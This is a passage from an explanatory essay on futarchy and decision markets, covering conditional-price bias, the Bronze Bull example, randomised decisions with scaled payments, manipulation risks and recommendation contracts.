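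Hanson also accepts that making some decisions at random would remove the bias, though he notes that this has a drawback. He thinks theory can only partly settle the issue, and hopes to run laboratory experiments.

### The trick coin

Dynomight then put forward a case in which the prices do determine the decision, which Hanson quotes in full in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Traders bet on two coins. Coin A is an ordinary coin with a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every flip, with a 59% chance that the result is heads. A day before the markets close, the organiser reveals whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. When the markets close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancels the other market.

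A trader who must choose a coin before the reveal should choose A, but she should pay far more for a contract on B than for one on A. If the reveal shows that B always lands heads, the B contract's price will rise to about $1, the organiser will flip B, and she will win. If it shows that B always lands tails, the price will collapse and she will get her money back. The contract is worth almost $1 before the reveal because it pays $1 whenever it isn't refunded.

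Bolton Bailey turned this thought experiment into a real market on Manifold, where people bet play money. Traders soon pushed coin B to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an essay from the site's newsletter. Another user opened derivative markets on the two coins, hoping to close the gap, but it stayed large.

Dynomight concluded that futarchy does not work in general, and that anyone who disagrees should state the extra assumptions that would prevent such prices. The newsletter's author agreed that the coin market was flawed but compared it to gerrymandering, which is a reason to draw election districts carefully rather than to give up on republics. The example needs known odds, a scheduled revelation about one of the options, and a market whose own prices pick the winner. The author considers all three artificial, though Hanson recommends the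 third.

The market confirmed that traders will price in news they expect to arrive before the decision. But it was a single play-money market, built to produce this effect and advertised as a test of it, so it doesn't show how common the effect is elsewhere. It also didn't lead to a mistake, because traders knew which kind of coin B was by the time the market closed. Dynomight acknowledged that the closing prices reflected causality.

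Dynomight's second version can lead to a mistake. The organiser now draws a number from 1 to 30 every day. On a 1, the market closes at once and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price. On a 2, the organiser reveals what kind of coin B is. On any other number, nothing happens.

Closing and revealing are equally likely to come first. Consider 200 runs in which B has the higher price at the start:

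- In 100 runs the market closes before the reveal. The organiser flips B, which lands heads 59 times.
- In the other 100 the reveal comes first. B is the always-heads coin in 59 runs, where its contracts stand and pay. In the remaining 41 the organiser flips A and refunds the bets on B.

The contract on B stands in 159 runs and pays out in 118 of them, so it is worth 118 ÷ 159, or about 74 cents. That is more than the 60 cents for A, so if the market closes early, the organiser flips B, the worse coin.

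Here the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but it could lower it by much more. If the chance that B was the always-heads coin were only 43%, its contract would still be worth slightly over 60 cents. If the market closed early, the organiser would then have a 43% chance of heads instead of 60%.

Hanson agrees that the prices in both versions are badly biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He adds that both contain the sequence he warns against. For the second, he recommends a separate market before each moment when the organiser might decide, with the options of flipping A, flipping B or waiting. Bets on B would stand only if the organiser flipped it now, without waiting for the reveal, so they would trade at 59 cents. This fix requires a new round of trading for every possible decision date, which would be demanding for a company, for example,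 that might replace its chief executive at any time.

The newsletter also describes an experiment in which Manifold's traders played a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles. Tumbles fixed his move before each round's betting began. The traders then bet on whether they would win the match given each of their three possible moves, and the site played the move with the highest price. The traders won 4–3. The newsletter's author doubts that this was a meaningful test, and players who chose at random would win half of such matches.

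### The Bronze Bull

Hanson's remedies assume that the confounding information comes from outside the market or from the decision makers. The Bronze Bull, an example from January 2026, supports the claim that traders can create the confounder among themselves.

Someone proposes to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue would do slightly more harm than good. But traders believe the market would approve it only if people were confident about the economy, and would reject it if they thought the money was needed elsewhere. Traders therefore expect prosperity if the bull is built, and bets on welfare conditional on building it trade at a high price.

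The effect shows up clearly in numbers. Let welfare be 1.0 in good times and 0.5 in bad times, with even odds. The market approves the bull with probability 0.8 in good times and 0.2 in bad times, and the bull lowers welfare by 0.05 in either. Out of 100 equally likely worlds:

| | Bull approved | Bull rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Good times | 40 worlds, welfare 0.95 | 10 worlds, welfare 1.00 |
| Bad times | 10 worlds, welfare 0.45 | 40 worlds, welfare 0.50 |
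| Average welfare | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The price given approval is 0.25 higher than the price given rejection, although the bull does harm in every world.

This gap has two parts. Without the bull, average welfare after a given decision is the bad-times level plus the difference between good and bad times, multiplied by the chance of good times given that decision. Approval adds the effect of the bull. Subtracting the price given rejection from the price given approval leaves

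price gap = (W in good times − W in bad times) × [P(good | approved) − P(good | rejected)] + effect of the policy

The first term, the signalling value of approval, is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = +0.30. The second term is −0.05, so their sum is +0.25.

If the policy works differently in good and bad times, the second term is the policy's average effect in the worlds where it passes. That average can also differ from the effect of imposing the policy everywhere.

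A trader who priced the bull by its effect alone would value approval at 0.70 and rejection at 0.75. She might sell approval contracts at 0.80, expecting to gain 0.10 on each. But those bets stand only if the bull is approved, and welfare averages 0.85 in those cases, so she loses an average of 0.05 on each.

The same formula can lead a market to reject a good policy. Suppose a government is considering a bailout before a possible crisis, and the bailout would raise welfare by 0.05 in both good times and bad. If the probability of approval is 0.2 in good times and 0.8 in bad times, approval is evidence of bad times. The signalling value is −0.30, so the price gap is 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25, and the market rejects the bailout.

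The signal matters most when traders are unsure how the economy is doing. If they were already 95% sure of good times, the gap in favour of the bull would shrink from 0.25 to about 0.03. Critics of futarchy find this especially damaging, because markets are most useful for pooling information when people are unsure.

They also suggest why traders might sustain such a belief. A trader who learns that bad times are coming wants to bet on low welfare, but if she has to spread her bets over both decisions, the market will cancel half of them. If everyone expects rejection in bad times, she can bet only on what happens after rejection and tie up less money in bets that get cancelled. Economists call the result a sunspot equilibrium, in which an arbitrary shared belief affects prices because everyone expects it to.

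### When the price gap makes the decision

The calculation assumes approval chances of 0.8 and 0.2. These could describe an advisory market, where the final decision is made by a legislature that knows more about the economy than the traders do. Under futarchy, however, the policy passes whenever the price gap is positive, so the approval chances have to follow from that rule.

In the example, traders set both prices without knowing whether times are good or bad, so the gap is +0.25 and the bull passes in all 100 worlds. The chance of approval is therefore 1 in both good and bad times. Approval now carries no news, and a contract that stands only if the bull passes is worth 0.75 − 0.05, or 0.70, instead of 0.85.

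The bull may still get built. Rejection never happens, so every bet conditional on it is cancelled, and traders lose no money by pricing those bets badly. If traders believe that a rejection would happen only because somebody had learned of a coming crisis, they may leave the price conditional on rejection at 0.60. The statue then gets built because of an untested belief about rejection, even though approval and prosperity are not actually correlated.

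A large trader could profit by overturning that belief. Suppose she has no private news and thinks nobody else does either. She buys rejection contracts from 0.60 until the price passes 0.70, and the market rejects the bull. She knows that her own purchases caused the rejection, so she expects average welfare of 0.75 and a gain of about 0.05 to 0.15 on each contract. If other traders outbid her and the bull passes after all, she gets a refund, while they will have paid more than 0.70 for approval contracts worth 0.70.

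The Bronze Bull argument's conclusion, that such a belief leaves nothing for a shrewd trader to exploit, is therefore too strong. It holds for traders who are too small to change the decision. It may also hold for a large trader who can't rule out that others know something she doesn't, because she can't tell selling by well-informed pessimists from selling by people who merely follow a superstition.

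The chance of approval can differ between good and bad times only if some trader knows something about the economy and the closing price gap depends on that information. If every trader can work out the information from the closing prices, they learn nothing more from the decision. If prices are still adjusting to the information in the final hours, anyone who bet earlier faces Hanson's sequence of price, then information, then decision, even though the information came from another trader.

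The Bronze Bull argument thus doesn't refute Hanson's reply, but it adds a requirement. When the prices determine the decision, they must already reflect what the traders know. An organiser can encourage this but can't guarantee it.

A misleading price need not cause a bad decision, even when some information is still missing. Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of heads, and the organiser will flip it only if its contract closes at 50 cents or more. There is a 50% chance that someone will work out the coin's actual chance of heads before the contract closes.

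While the price is below 50 cents, the bet will stand only if someone discovers that the coin is the better one, so each contract is worth 60 cents and people buy. If they pushed the price above 50 cents, the bet would also stand when nobody had discovered anything. It would then stand in 75 of 100 runs and pay in 35, making each contract worth 47 cents. Nobody wants to buy at more than 50 cents on those terms, so the price settles just below that. Without further information the coin has only a 40% chance of heads, so the price is almost ten points too high as a forecast but still leads to the correct decision.

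The trick coin comes out differently because the possible good news about it is so large that its contract is worth more than the rival's, even if the organiser might flip the coin before the reveal.

Errors can also persist in prices that are far too low to affect the decision. A commenter on *conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* points out that a trader who sees a price of 10% and thinks it should be 5% has little reason to correct it, because she expects the market to cancel her bet.

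### Ford's feature markets

Critics of futarchy have cited Ford's internal markets as evidence from a working organisation. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran markets on whether customers would like proposed features, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner, if Ford tested them through conventional market research. The research was expensive, and Ford hoped the prices would help it decide which features to test.

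Partway through, Ford turned the markets into a contest in guessing what other traders thought, because paying out on the results would have told traders which features it had tested and how customers had responded. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, who studied the data, found an optimism bias before the change: features with low and middling prices did worse than their prices implied.

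Critics suggest this was decision selection bias. An employee who thought an in-car vacuum cleaner was a silly idea might reason that Ford would test it only if managers knew something in its favour, and so bid more than her own opinion justified.

The data fit this explanation poorly. Ford could settle bets only on the features it tested. If employees had judged correctly what the decision to test a feature revealed about it, their prices would have been too high for features in general but right for the tested ones. Prices were too high even for tested features, so employees overestimated how much that decision revealed or were simply too optimistic. To find out which, Ford would have had to compare the features its managers picked with others that it tested regardless of merit. The markets were also advisory, because managers made the final choice, and Hanson already expects bias in advisory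 markets unless the managers trade or disclose what they know.

### Whether the flaw is evidential decision theory

If EDT is the right way to choose, a decision maker should want E[W | A], even when it differs from the action's causal effect. The most familiar argument for EDT is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem leave far richer, on average, than people who take both.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, argues that someone who faced the problem many times, and learned by repeating whichever choice had paid best so far, would end up taking one box. They would be comparing the average payoff given each choice, as EDT does.

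Another argument for acting on EDT requires little confidence in it. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues consider an altruist who thinks CDT is more likely to be correct but isn't sure. CDT counts only what her own choice causes, while EDT also treats her choice as evidence about what everyone who reasons as she does will choose. If there are many such people, far more is at stake for her if EDT is true, so they argue that she should hedge by acting on EDT. The argument would apply to a futarchy only if its decisions were good evidence about decisions elsewhere, and it would give no reason to build the bull.

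The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1981 that EDT recommends "managing the news", or choosing actions because they would be good signs rather than because they would do good. Isaacs and Levinstein agree in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), but think Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, since some rival theories also recommend taking one box there. The argument from success is also limited, because EDT's followers don't always do best. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that if both boxes are transparent, EDT recommends taking both, as CDT does, while people who follow another theory and would take only one generally find the million in it.

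Most of the examples against futarchy don't depend on this dispute. Dynomight compares conditional prices to observational statistics, where two things can be correlated without either causing the other. This comparison describes the problem better than "EDT" does, because a sensible follower of EDT would avoid most of these mistakes. Schwarz gives the example of someone who notices that First Class passengers are rich and concludes that she should fly First Class. No existing decision theory recommends this. She already knows how much money she has, so buying an expensive ticket wouldn't give her any good news about it.

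An official who followed EDT would treat the Bronze Bull the same way. Given everything she already knew about the economy, approving the statue would give her no further evidence about whether times were good, so she would weigh only its cost and reject it. In symbols, EDT evaluates an action by E[W | A, K], where K is everything the decision maker knows when she chooses. A price set earlier, or by people who know less, averages over many possible values of K, so it can favour an action that EDT would reject once K was known.

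Hanson's fixes bring the prices closer to what EDT requires by making them reflect K before the decision. For ordinary policies this also satisfies CDT, because the two theories agree when an action carries no news beyond its effects.

In Newcomb's problem, conditional and causal estimates differ even if the player lets the prices choose her boxes the moment trading closes, with no new information in between. If the predictor has correctly forecast the closing prices, bets on her getting a million dollars still trade far higher given one box than given both, because her choice is evidence of what the predictor put in the box. This is a counterexample to Hanson's claim that the two estimates differ only when someone decides using information that the prices lack.

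## Choosing at random and scaling the payments

A company can remove both the trader's reason to misreport and the gap between conditional prices and causal effects if it sometimes picks its action by lottery and also pays more for forecasts about actions it was unlikely to take. Chen and colleagues worked out how much more it must pay for those forecasts.

### The mechanism

1. Traders change the forecasts for every action in turn, as in Hanson's design, until the market closes.
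2. The company uses the final forecasts to give each action a probability above zero. For example, it might give 90% to the action with the best forecast and share the other 10% among the rest.
3. It draws one action with those probabilities and carries it out, even if the forecast for that action is poor.
4. After observing the outcome, it works out each trader's score for that action, new forecast minus old, and divides it by the probability the action had in the draw. Forecasts about the other actions earn nothing.

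Suppose solar has probability φ in the draw, and a trader thinks her change to the solar forecast would earn s on average if the company scored it. She receives s ÷ φ on average if the draw picks solar, and nothing for that change otherwise. Her expected payment for it is therefore

φ × (s ÷ φ) = s

The probability cancels, as it does for wind, so she expects to earn exactly what she would in two ordinary prediction markets that both settled. She can't raise that sum by steering the company towards either action, so under a strictly proper scoring rule she does best by reporting her true beliefs in each market.

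Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know which questions he tends to pick, they will neglect the others. But if he might pick any question, and divides its mark by the chance of picking it, each student's expected grade is the same as if he had marked everything.

The expert who lied about wind now loses money by lying. As before, the market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5, while she believes 1/3 and 2/5. The company gives probability 0.9 to the action with the better final forecast and 0.1 to the other. These are her payments in dollars under the quadratic rule:

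| Her report | Action drawn | Probability | If profit | If loss | Adds to her expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Solar | 0.1 | −6.67 | 6.67 | 0.22 |
| Truth | Wind | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind has no chance | Solar | 0.9 | −0.74 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Wind has no chance | Wind | 0.1 | −12.80 | 3.20 | −0.32 |

She earns 2/9 of a dollar, about 22 cents, by telling the truth and loses about 10 cents with the lie. A smaller lie that puts wind just under 1/3 still changes which action gets the 90%, but she earns about a cent less than she would by telling the truth.

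Dividing the score matters as much as drawing at random. If the company drew at the same odds but paid the score without dividing it, she would expect about 2 cents for reporting truthfully and 17 cents for saying that wind has no chance.

These results, like the earlier incentive results, hold only for myopic traders. Chen and colleagues show that if what traders know about solar is unrelated to wind, existing theorems on how prediction markets pool information also apply to decision markets. They leave open what happens when the same information is relevant to both solar and wind.

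### Why every action needs a chance

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision rule can be part of a strictly proper decision market if and only if it has full support, meaning that it always gives every option some chance of being chosen. A company with twenty options therefore can't toss a coin between the best two and ignore the rest if it wants its market to be strictly proper.

The "if" half holds because the mechanism above works for any rule with full support. The "only if" half uses the earlier argument about untested forecasts. If the market ends at forecasts for which the rule gives wind no chance of being chosen, two traders who disagree only about wind expect the same payment from any report, so no payment formula can make honest reporting the only best choice for each of them.

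As a small exception, a company with a single expert can give an action zero probability after certain forecasts. However, each of these forecasts has another arbitrarily close to it after which every action has a positive probability of being chosen. Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone could make use of this exception.

They also describe every strictly proper decision market. Let F be the whole grid of forecasts and G any strictly convex function of that grid, with slope G′. If the draw picks action a and outcome o follows, a forecast's score is

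G(F) − G′(F)·F + G′(F)[a, o] ÷ φ(a)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Only the last term depends on what happened, and the company divides that term by the probability of the action.

Traders don't need to know the odds when they trade. They only need to trust that every action will have some chance of being chosen and that the company will divide payments by the true probability. The company can therefore set the odds after reading the final forecasts.

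### What the lottery costs

The most obvious drawback is that the company sometimes takes an action it believes is worse. In the energy example, after the expert's honest report, the company builds solar a tenth of the time, which lowers its overall chance of profit from 40% to about 39.3%. The loss is small because the two options have similar chances of profit. If one option could bankrupt the company, even a 1% chance of taking it might be too high.

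The company can pick bad options less often, but then it has to scale the payments up further. When solar has a 10% chance, the honest expert wins or loses $6.67 if the draw picks it. At 1% the amount is $66.67, and at 0.1% it is $667. Her expected gain is 22 cents in all three cases.

The company's risk grows in the same way. With voided bets and an opening forecast of 50%, it could lose at most 50 cents under the quadratic rule. With scaled payments, it could lose 50 cents divided by the probability of the action it draws. Chen and colleagues point out in their earlier paper that the company's worst-case loss has no limit if a decision rule lets an action's probability get arbitrarily close to zero.

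They suggest choosing the probabilities to fit the company's budget. For each action, the company finds the smallest probability at which its largest possible payment stays within the budget, and it gives the remaining probability to the action it prefers. Suppose both forecasts opened at 50%, and solar's ended at 1/3 and wind's at 2/5. Before scaling, the most the company could owe on solar is 7/9 − 1/2, or about 28 cents. With a budget of $5, solar's probability must be at least 5.6%, so wind can have 94.4%. With a budget of $50, solar's probability can be as low as 0.56%.

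The average bill is also larger, because the company now pays for knowledge about every action, including those it doesn't take. With twenty options, its expected payment could be as high as $10, instead of at most 50 cents.

### What the forecasts now measure

The lottery was meant to make traders honest, but it also changes what an honest trader forecasts. Suppose the draw is independent of everything else that could affect the outcomes. Then the situations where the draw picks wind at 10% odds are a fair sample of all the situations where wind had 10% odds. Dividing the payment by 0.1 makes each of them count ten times, which makes up for the nine in ten where the draw picked solar. A trader's average payment for a wind forecast therefore covers every situation, including those where the company builds solar. Her best forecast is E[W | do(A)], the average outcome if someone imposed the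 action in every situation.

This holds even if news arrives after she trades and changes the odds of the draw, as it does in Dynomight's trick-coin market. There, coin A has a 60% chance of heads, and coin B has a 59% chance of being the always-heads coin. In a modified version, the organiser flips the coin with the higher closing price with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and scales the gains and losses. A trader buys a contract on B for x before the news arrives.

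- In 59 of 100 runs, B always lands heads and has the higher price. The organiser flips it with probability 0.9 and pays her (1 − x) ÷ 0.9, so she gains 1 − x on average.
- In the other 41, B always lands tails. The organiser flips it with probability 0.1 and charges her x ÷ 0.1, so she loses x on average.

Over all the runs, she expects to gain 0.59 − x, so the contract is worth 59 cents. This is correctly below the 60 cents for coin A. With the same lottery but no scaling, the contract would be worth about 93 cents.

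### Two claims that no payment scheme can work

The mechanism appears to conflict with two well-known arguments against futarchy. The first is Dynomight's theorem, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, that no way of paying traders will always make them bid their true beliefs.

The theorem concerns a market that flips a coin only if the closing price reaches some threshold, say 50 cents. A trader who pays x receives a payout that may depend in any way on x, the closing price and the outcome, except that she gets x back if the price closes below the threshold.

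Suppose two traders both think there is a 50% chance that the price will reach 50 cents. If it does, they expect the same closing prices and give the coin a 60% chance of heads. If it doesn't, one gives heads a 20% chance and the other 40%. Overall, the first trader gives heads a 40% chance and the second 50%. But both get their money back in the only case they disagree about, so every contract is worth the same to both of them and no payout formula can make them bid differently.

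A reader found a gap in the original proof, which assumed only that the traders agreed on the average outcome above the threshold. They must agree on the full range of prices and outcomes there, and Dynomight corrected the assumption. The repaired theorem is right, and its proof has the same structure as the full-support proof of Chen and colleagues. But because of its restriction on refunds, the theorem covers only markets where the organiser never flips a rejected coin. If the organiser flips a rejected coin a tenth of the time and scales the payments, the two traders no longer expect the same payout, and each does best by bidding her own estimate. Dynomight acknowledges that the flaw can be fixed, but says that every fix has drawbacks.

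The Bronze Bull argument leads to the broader claim that no payment scheme can both reward traders for revealing causal effects and let anyone act on what they reveal. On this argument, if prices influence decisions predictably, traders must account for that influence, and their prices become conditional estimates again.

This is correct for ordinary contracts, even with some randomisation. Suppose a coin flip overrides the Bronze Bull market in 5% of decisions. The chance of approval falls from 0.8 to 0.785 in good times and rises from 0.2 to 0.215 in bad times, so the signalling term falls only from 0.30 to 0.285. The statue does 0.05 of harm, so approving it still looks 0.235 better than rejecting it. The harm would outweigh the signal only if coin flips settled more than five in six decisions.

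Scaling the payments changes the answer. With the same 5% override, the option the market favours has a 97.5% chance of being chosen and the other has 2.5%. Dividing payments by these probabilities gives good and bad times equal weight in both markets, so approval is worth (0.95 + 0.45) ÷ 2 = 0.70 and rejection is worth (1.00 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.75. The gap is −0.05, the true effect of the statue. At those prices the market would stop favouring the statue, but the calculation gives the same result however often the market favours it. Prices still influence the decision, but traders can ignore that influence because it cancels out of their expected payments.

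So the broader claim isn't true of all payment schemes. But the positive result makes demanding assumptions. Traders must be risk-neutral, care only about their market payments, and be able to cover losses many times larger than usual. The odds of each decision must also be known. If a legislature approves statues by its own judgement, nobody knows the probability it gave to each decision. Dividing payments by its overall approval rate wouldn't help, because that scales every approval contract equally and leaves good times overrepresented.

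### Settling only the random decisions

In 2022, Dynomight proposed another design, which avoids the need for known odds in most decisions. The organiser rolls a twenty-sided die. If it shows 1 to 19, she refunds every bet and decides however she likes. If it shows 20, the bets stand and she decides by coin flip.

A bet now stands only when the coin has chosen the action, so its price estimates E[W | do(A)]. In the other 95% of cases, the organiser refunds the bets and can decide using the prices and any private information she has. Contrary to the Bronze Bull argument, traders have no reason to price in how she decides in those cases, unless they profit from the decision itself.

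*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, recommends the same design with a random decision only 0.1% of the time. The options needn't have equal probabilities in the random choice. An organiser who thinks one option is terrible can give it a small probability, provided the prices don't affect the probabilities.

A commenter tested the design on Newcomb's problem and found that the answer depends on what the predictor can foresee. Suppose the predictor can't foresee the random choices and fills the box according to what the player does when she decides for herself. The box then has the same contents whichever option is chosen at random, so both contracts have the same price, and the player takes both boxes for the extra $1,000, as CDT recommends. The predictor expects this and leaves the box empty. If the predictor can foresee the random choices too,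 the contents depend on them, so the contract for taking one box trades at a much higher price and the player takes one box.

Few people will study a question for a thousandth of the usual reward, so the payments have to be larger. In the post's example, an organiser who would normally subsidise a market with $10,000 instead offers $10 million, to be paid only if the bets stand. An insurer could take on that risk for about $10,010. Commenters objected that somebody still has to tie up money that could earn around 5% in Treasury bills. One commenter suggested running a thousand markets on different questions and announcing that only one, picked at random, will count. A trader can then use the same money to back bets in all of them.

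### Pork, Inc.

The strongest practical objection to this design is the Bronze Bull argument. In it, a government must award a contract to Pork, Inc. or to a better but poorer firm, Honest Little Guy. Bets settle in the 1% of cases where a coin flip decides who gets the contract. In the other 99%, officials choose the firm with the higher market price 80% of the time.

Let B be what the contract is worth to Pork, and let L be the money it spends on pushing up its own price, all of which it loses if its bets stand. They stand only when the coin picks Pork, which happens in 0.5% of cases. Pork's expected gain is

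0.99 × 0.8 × B − 0.005 × L

which is positive until L reaches about 158 times B. If the contract is worth $1 million to Pork, it can put up to $158 million behind its own price and still expect to come out ahead.

This somewhat overstates the gain from manipulation. If the officials otherwise pick the firm with the lower price, Pork would win about a fifth of the time without spending anything. Subtracting that chance lowers the break-even point to about 119 times B, which is still very large.

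Other traders could profit by betting against Pork, but refunds discourage them. Suppose a trader considers locking up $1 million for a month on a bet that stands 0.5% of the time, and she expects to make $100,000 if it stands. Her average profit is $500, but at 5% a year she gives up about $4,200 in interest. She stays out unless Pork has distorted the prices far more than in this example.

One reply to the argument proposes "lottery collateral" to fix this. A provider sells claims that pay $1 only if the random draw makes the bet stand. If the chance of that is 0.5%, claims that could pay out $1 million should cost about $5,000. The trader posts them as collateral instead of cash and gives up only about $21 in interest, so even a modest mispricing is worth correcting. The provider doesn't have to worry that buyers know more about their chances than it does, since a public lottery decides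 who gets paid. It could also hold less money in reserve by arranging claims on different markets so that they rarely pay out together.

Lottery collateral would help honest traders compete, but Pork can buy it too. The 158-fold figure is large only because the loss is so unlikely. Pork's expected loss at that point is 0.005 × 158B, or about 0.8B, which is what manipulation is worth to it. If both sides can get collateral cheaply, the problem becomes the familiar one of a rich trader with a stake in the decision. The proposal also needs a provider whom everyone trusts to pay when the rare draw comes up.

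With scaled payments, if Pork bids its own contract up and wins the 97.5% chance, it will nearly always lose money, because its overpriced bets will nearly always stand. It might prefer to bid down its rival's contract, since those bets stand only 2.5% of the time. But when they do stand, they are forty times their normal size, so the organiser has to make sure in advance that Pork can pay.

### Ignoring the draw

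In either design, someone must carry out the randomly chosen action. Suppose the energy market closes with solar at 1/3 and wind at 2/5, and the draw picks solar. The managers now have good evidence that solar is the worse investment, and nothing physically stops them from building wind. Chen and colleagues call the commitment to follow the draw "possibly noncredible". If traders expect the managers to ignore such a draw, solar effectively has no chance of being built, and traders again have the old reasons to lie.

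Scaling the payments gives the company another reason to ignore an unlikely draw, because it may then owe ten or a hundred times the usual amount. The comments on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* suggest that an exchange could run the lottery in public. That would expose any manager who misreported the result, but the company would still need a contract or rule that forced it to act on the draw.

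A lottery can also choose only among actions the decision maker can take at will. One commenter wanted to know how likely Apple would be to win if it sued him, but he couldn't randomize whether Apple sued. Another wondered about the effect of writing the most highly rated piece of *Narnia* fan fiction, but a lottery can't ensure that a story gets the highest rating.

The post suggests that real institutions already supply some of the needed randomness, since leaders sometimes act erratically or ignore the markets. This could slightly narrow the gap between conditional and causal estimates. But it can't replace a proper random draw, because there are no published odds to divide the payments by, and a leader's erratic behavior may affect the outcome in other ways.

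### Trading securities instead of reporting forecasts

In the original mechanism, traders report probabilities and accept debts that depend on the draw. Chen and colleagues left open how to run it through ordinary buying and selling. Wang and Pfeiffer solved this with securities that each pay 1 ÷ φ, where φ is the probability of drawing the security's action, if that action is drawn and the security's outcome occurs. Otherwise they pay nothing.

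Suppose a security on "solar makes a profit" costs 33 cents. If solar ends up with a 10% chance of being drawn, the security pays $10 when the company builds solar and makes a profit. A buyer who thinks solar has a 1/3 chance of profit expects to receive 0.1 × 1/3 × $10, or about 33 cents. The security carries no refund, unlike a conditional contract, so she loses her 33 cents if the draw picks wind. Wang and Pfeiffer proved that if all securities on an action pay the same fixed amount when they win, that amount must be $1 divided by the action's chance of being drawn to always give traders the same expected payment as the scoring version.

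The two versions differ in who bears the risk. In Wang and Pfeiffer's example, a trader under the logarithmic rule raises one action's chance of success from 50% to 88% and lowers another's from 50% to 27%. In the securities version, she does this by buying three securities for a total of $2.05. Their formulas give the following worst-case losses, in dollars:

| Chance of drawing the first action | Trader, scoring | Trader, securities | Market creator, scoring | Market creator, securities |
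|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.87 | 2.05 | 1.13 | 1.95 |
| 10% | 14.34 | 2.05 | 5.66 | 17.95 |
| 1% | 143.38 | 2.05 | 56.62 | 197.95 |

With securities, a trader can never lose more than she paid, so the exchange doesn't have to collect debts from her. The market creator bears the risk of large losses instead, and no deposit fixed in advance is sure to cover them, because traders can buy any number of securities on an action that turns out to have a small chance of being chosen.

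Outsiders can take over some of this risk. In an ordinary prediction market, a trader who buys one security on every outcome always gets her dollar back. Here, a complete set for one action costs $1 and pays 1 ÷ φ if the draw picks that action and nothing otherwise, so it is in effect a fairly priced lottery ticket. Insurers could sell these sets, collecting $1 for each and covering any payout. Their trades wouldn't change the forecasts, and the market creator would again have a predictable maximum loss. The insurers would need large reserves, like the provider of lottery collateral.

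### Training programs to trade

In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) tested scaled payments on simple learning programs. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of its own pick. The problem is "contextual" if the learner gets hints before each choice.

In their simulations, programs make forecasts for a decision maker who picks one of two urns and wants a red-type urn. Two thirds of the balls in a red-type urn are red, compared with one third in a blue-type urn. Each program draws one ball, looks at it and puts it back. The programs then take turns updating a shared forecast for both urns. The decision maker picks the urn with the better final forecast 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time. It scores each program's change to the forecast with the logarithmic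 rule, then divides that score by the probability it had given to picking the chosen urn. Each program starts with random weights and adjusts them over many rounds to raise its score.

Wang and Pfeiffer ran the market with 3, 5, 9 and 15 programs, each of which saw one ball and did not show it to the others. They compared each group with a single program that saw all the balls. The final forecasts of both the groups and the single program came close to those of an ideal reasoner with all the information, and the decision maker did about equally well with either. It did somewhat worse than the ideal reasoner because it picked the less promising urn a tenth of the time. To get the mean squared error below 0.005, the single program needed more training as the number of balls grew, while the groups needed about the same amount at every size.

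The experimenters then removed the lottery and always picked the urn with the better forecast. Most programs trading alone still learned to report accurately, even though lying would have earned them more. Some learned to give one urn a falsely low forecast after drawing a red ball from the other, which is the energy expert's trick applied to good news. None learned to do this after a blue ball, when lying earns more only if the program lowers the other urn's forecast much further. A method that improves by small steps has trouble finding such a strategy.

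With three programs and no lottery, the first program learned to exaggerate the chances of both urns, and the two after it learned to correct the exaggeration. The final forecasts were about as accurate as with the lottery, but the first program collected most of the reward.

The lottery's main benefit here was a fairer division of the payments, and the decision maker might have done better without it. But the programs were very simple. Each had twelve adjustable weights and a fixed place in the trading order, and none had a stake in which urn the decision maker picked. A trader who could reason about the payment rule would have found the lies these programs missed.

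## Paying for a recommendation instead of a forecast

A company that refuses to build the worse power plant, even one time in ten, can't use a lottery to keep its forecasters honest. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a company ask one expert which option to take, instead of requesting a forecast for every option. The company always takes the option she recommends, and pays her once it has seen how that option turned out.

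### A share of the result

The simplest payment is a percentage of the profit. Suppose a successful plant would earn the company $1 million and a failed one nothing, and the company promises the expert 1%. She still believes solar has a 1/3 chance of success and wind 2/5. She expects $4,000 if she recommends wind and about $3,333 if she recommends solar, so she recommends wind. The same honest advice earned her nothing in Hanson's design, where she did better by lying about wind.

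The adviser is paid a fixed fraction of what the company gets, so the option that is best for the company is also best for her. She makes no forecast about the rejected option, so it doesn't matter that nobody could test one.

The expert must receive the same fraction of the profit, however large the profit is. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* warns against a payment that grows exponentially with the result. Suppose one project would earn $1 million for certain, and another has a 40% chance of earning $2 million and otherwise earns nothing. The safe project earns $200,000 more on average. But if the company pays the expert e^y, where y is the profit in millions, she recommends the gamble, because she expects 0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6 × 1, or 3.56, from it and only 2.72 from the safe project.

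### Which preferences a payment can serve

Some decision makers don't aim for the highest average profit. Chen and colleagues define a recommendation rule as a payment formula that always leads the expert to recommend what the decision maker would choose if it had her information. They show that, apart from a technical condition, such a rule exists exactly when the decision maker's preferences have a "convex weak utility representation".

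Each option can be treated as a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A weak utility representation assigns every lottery a number, so that if the decision maker strictly prefers one lottery to another, the preferred one has the higher number. It is called "weak" because two lotteries that the decision maker likes equally may have different numbers. The representation is convex if a mixture of lotteries never has a number above the average of their numbers. For example, a coin flip between two lotteries can't have a number higher than the average of their two numbers.

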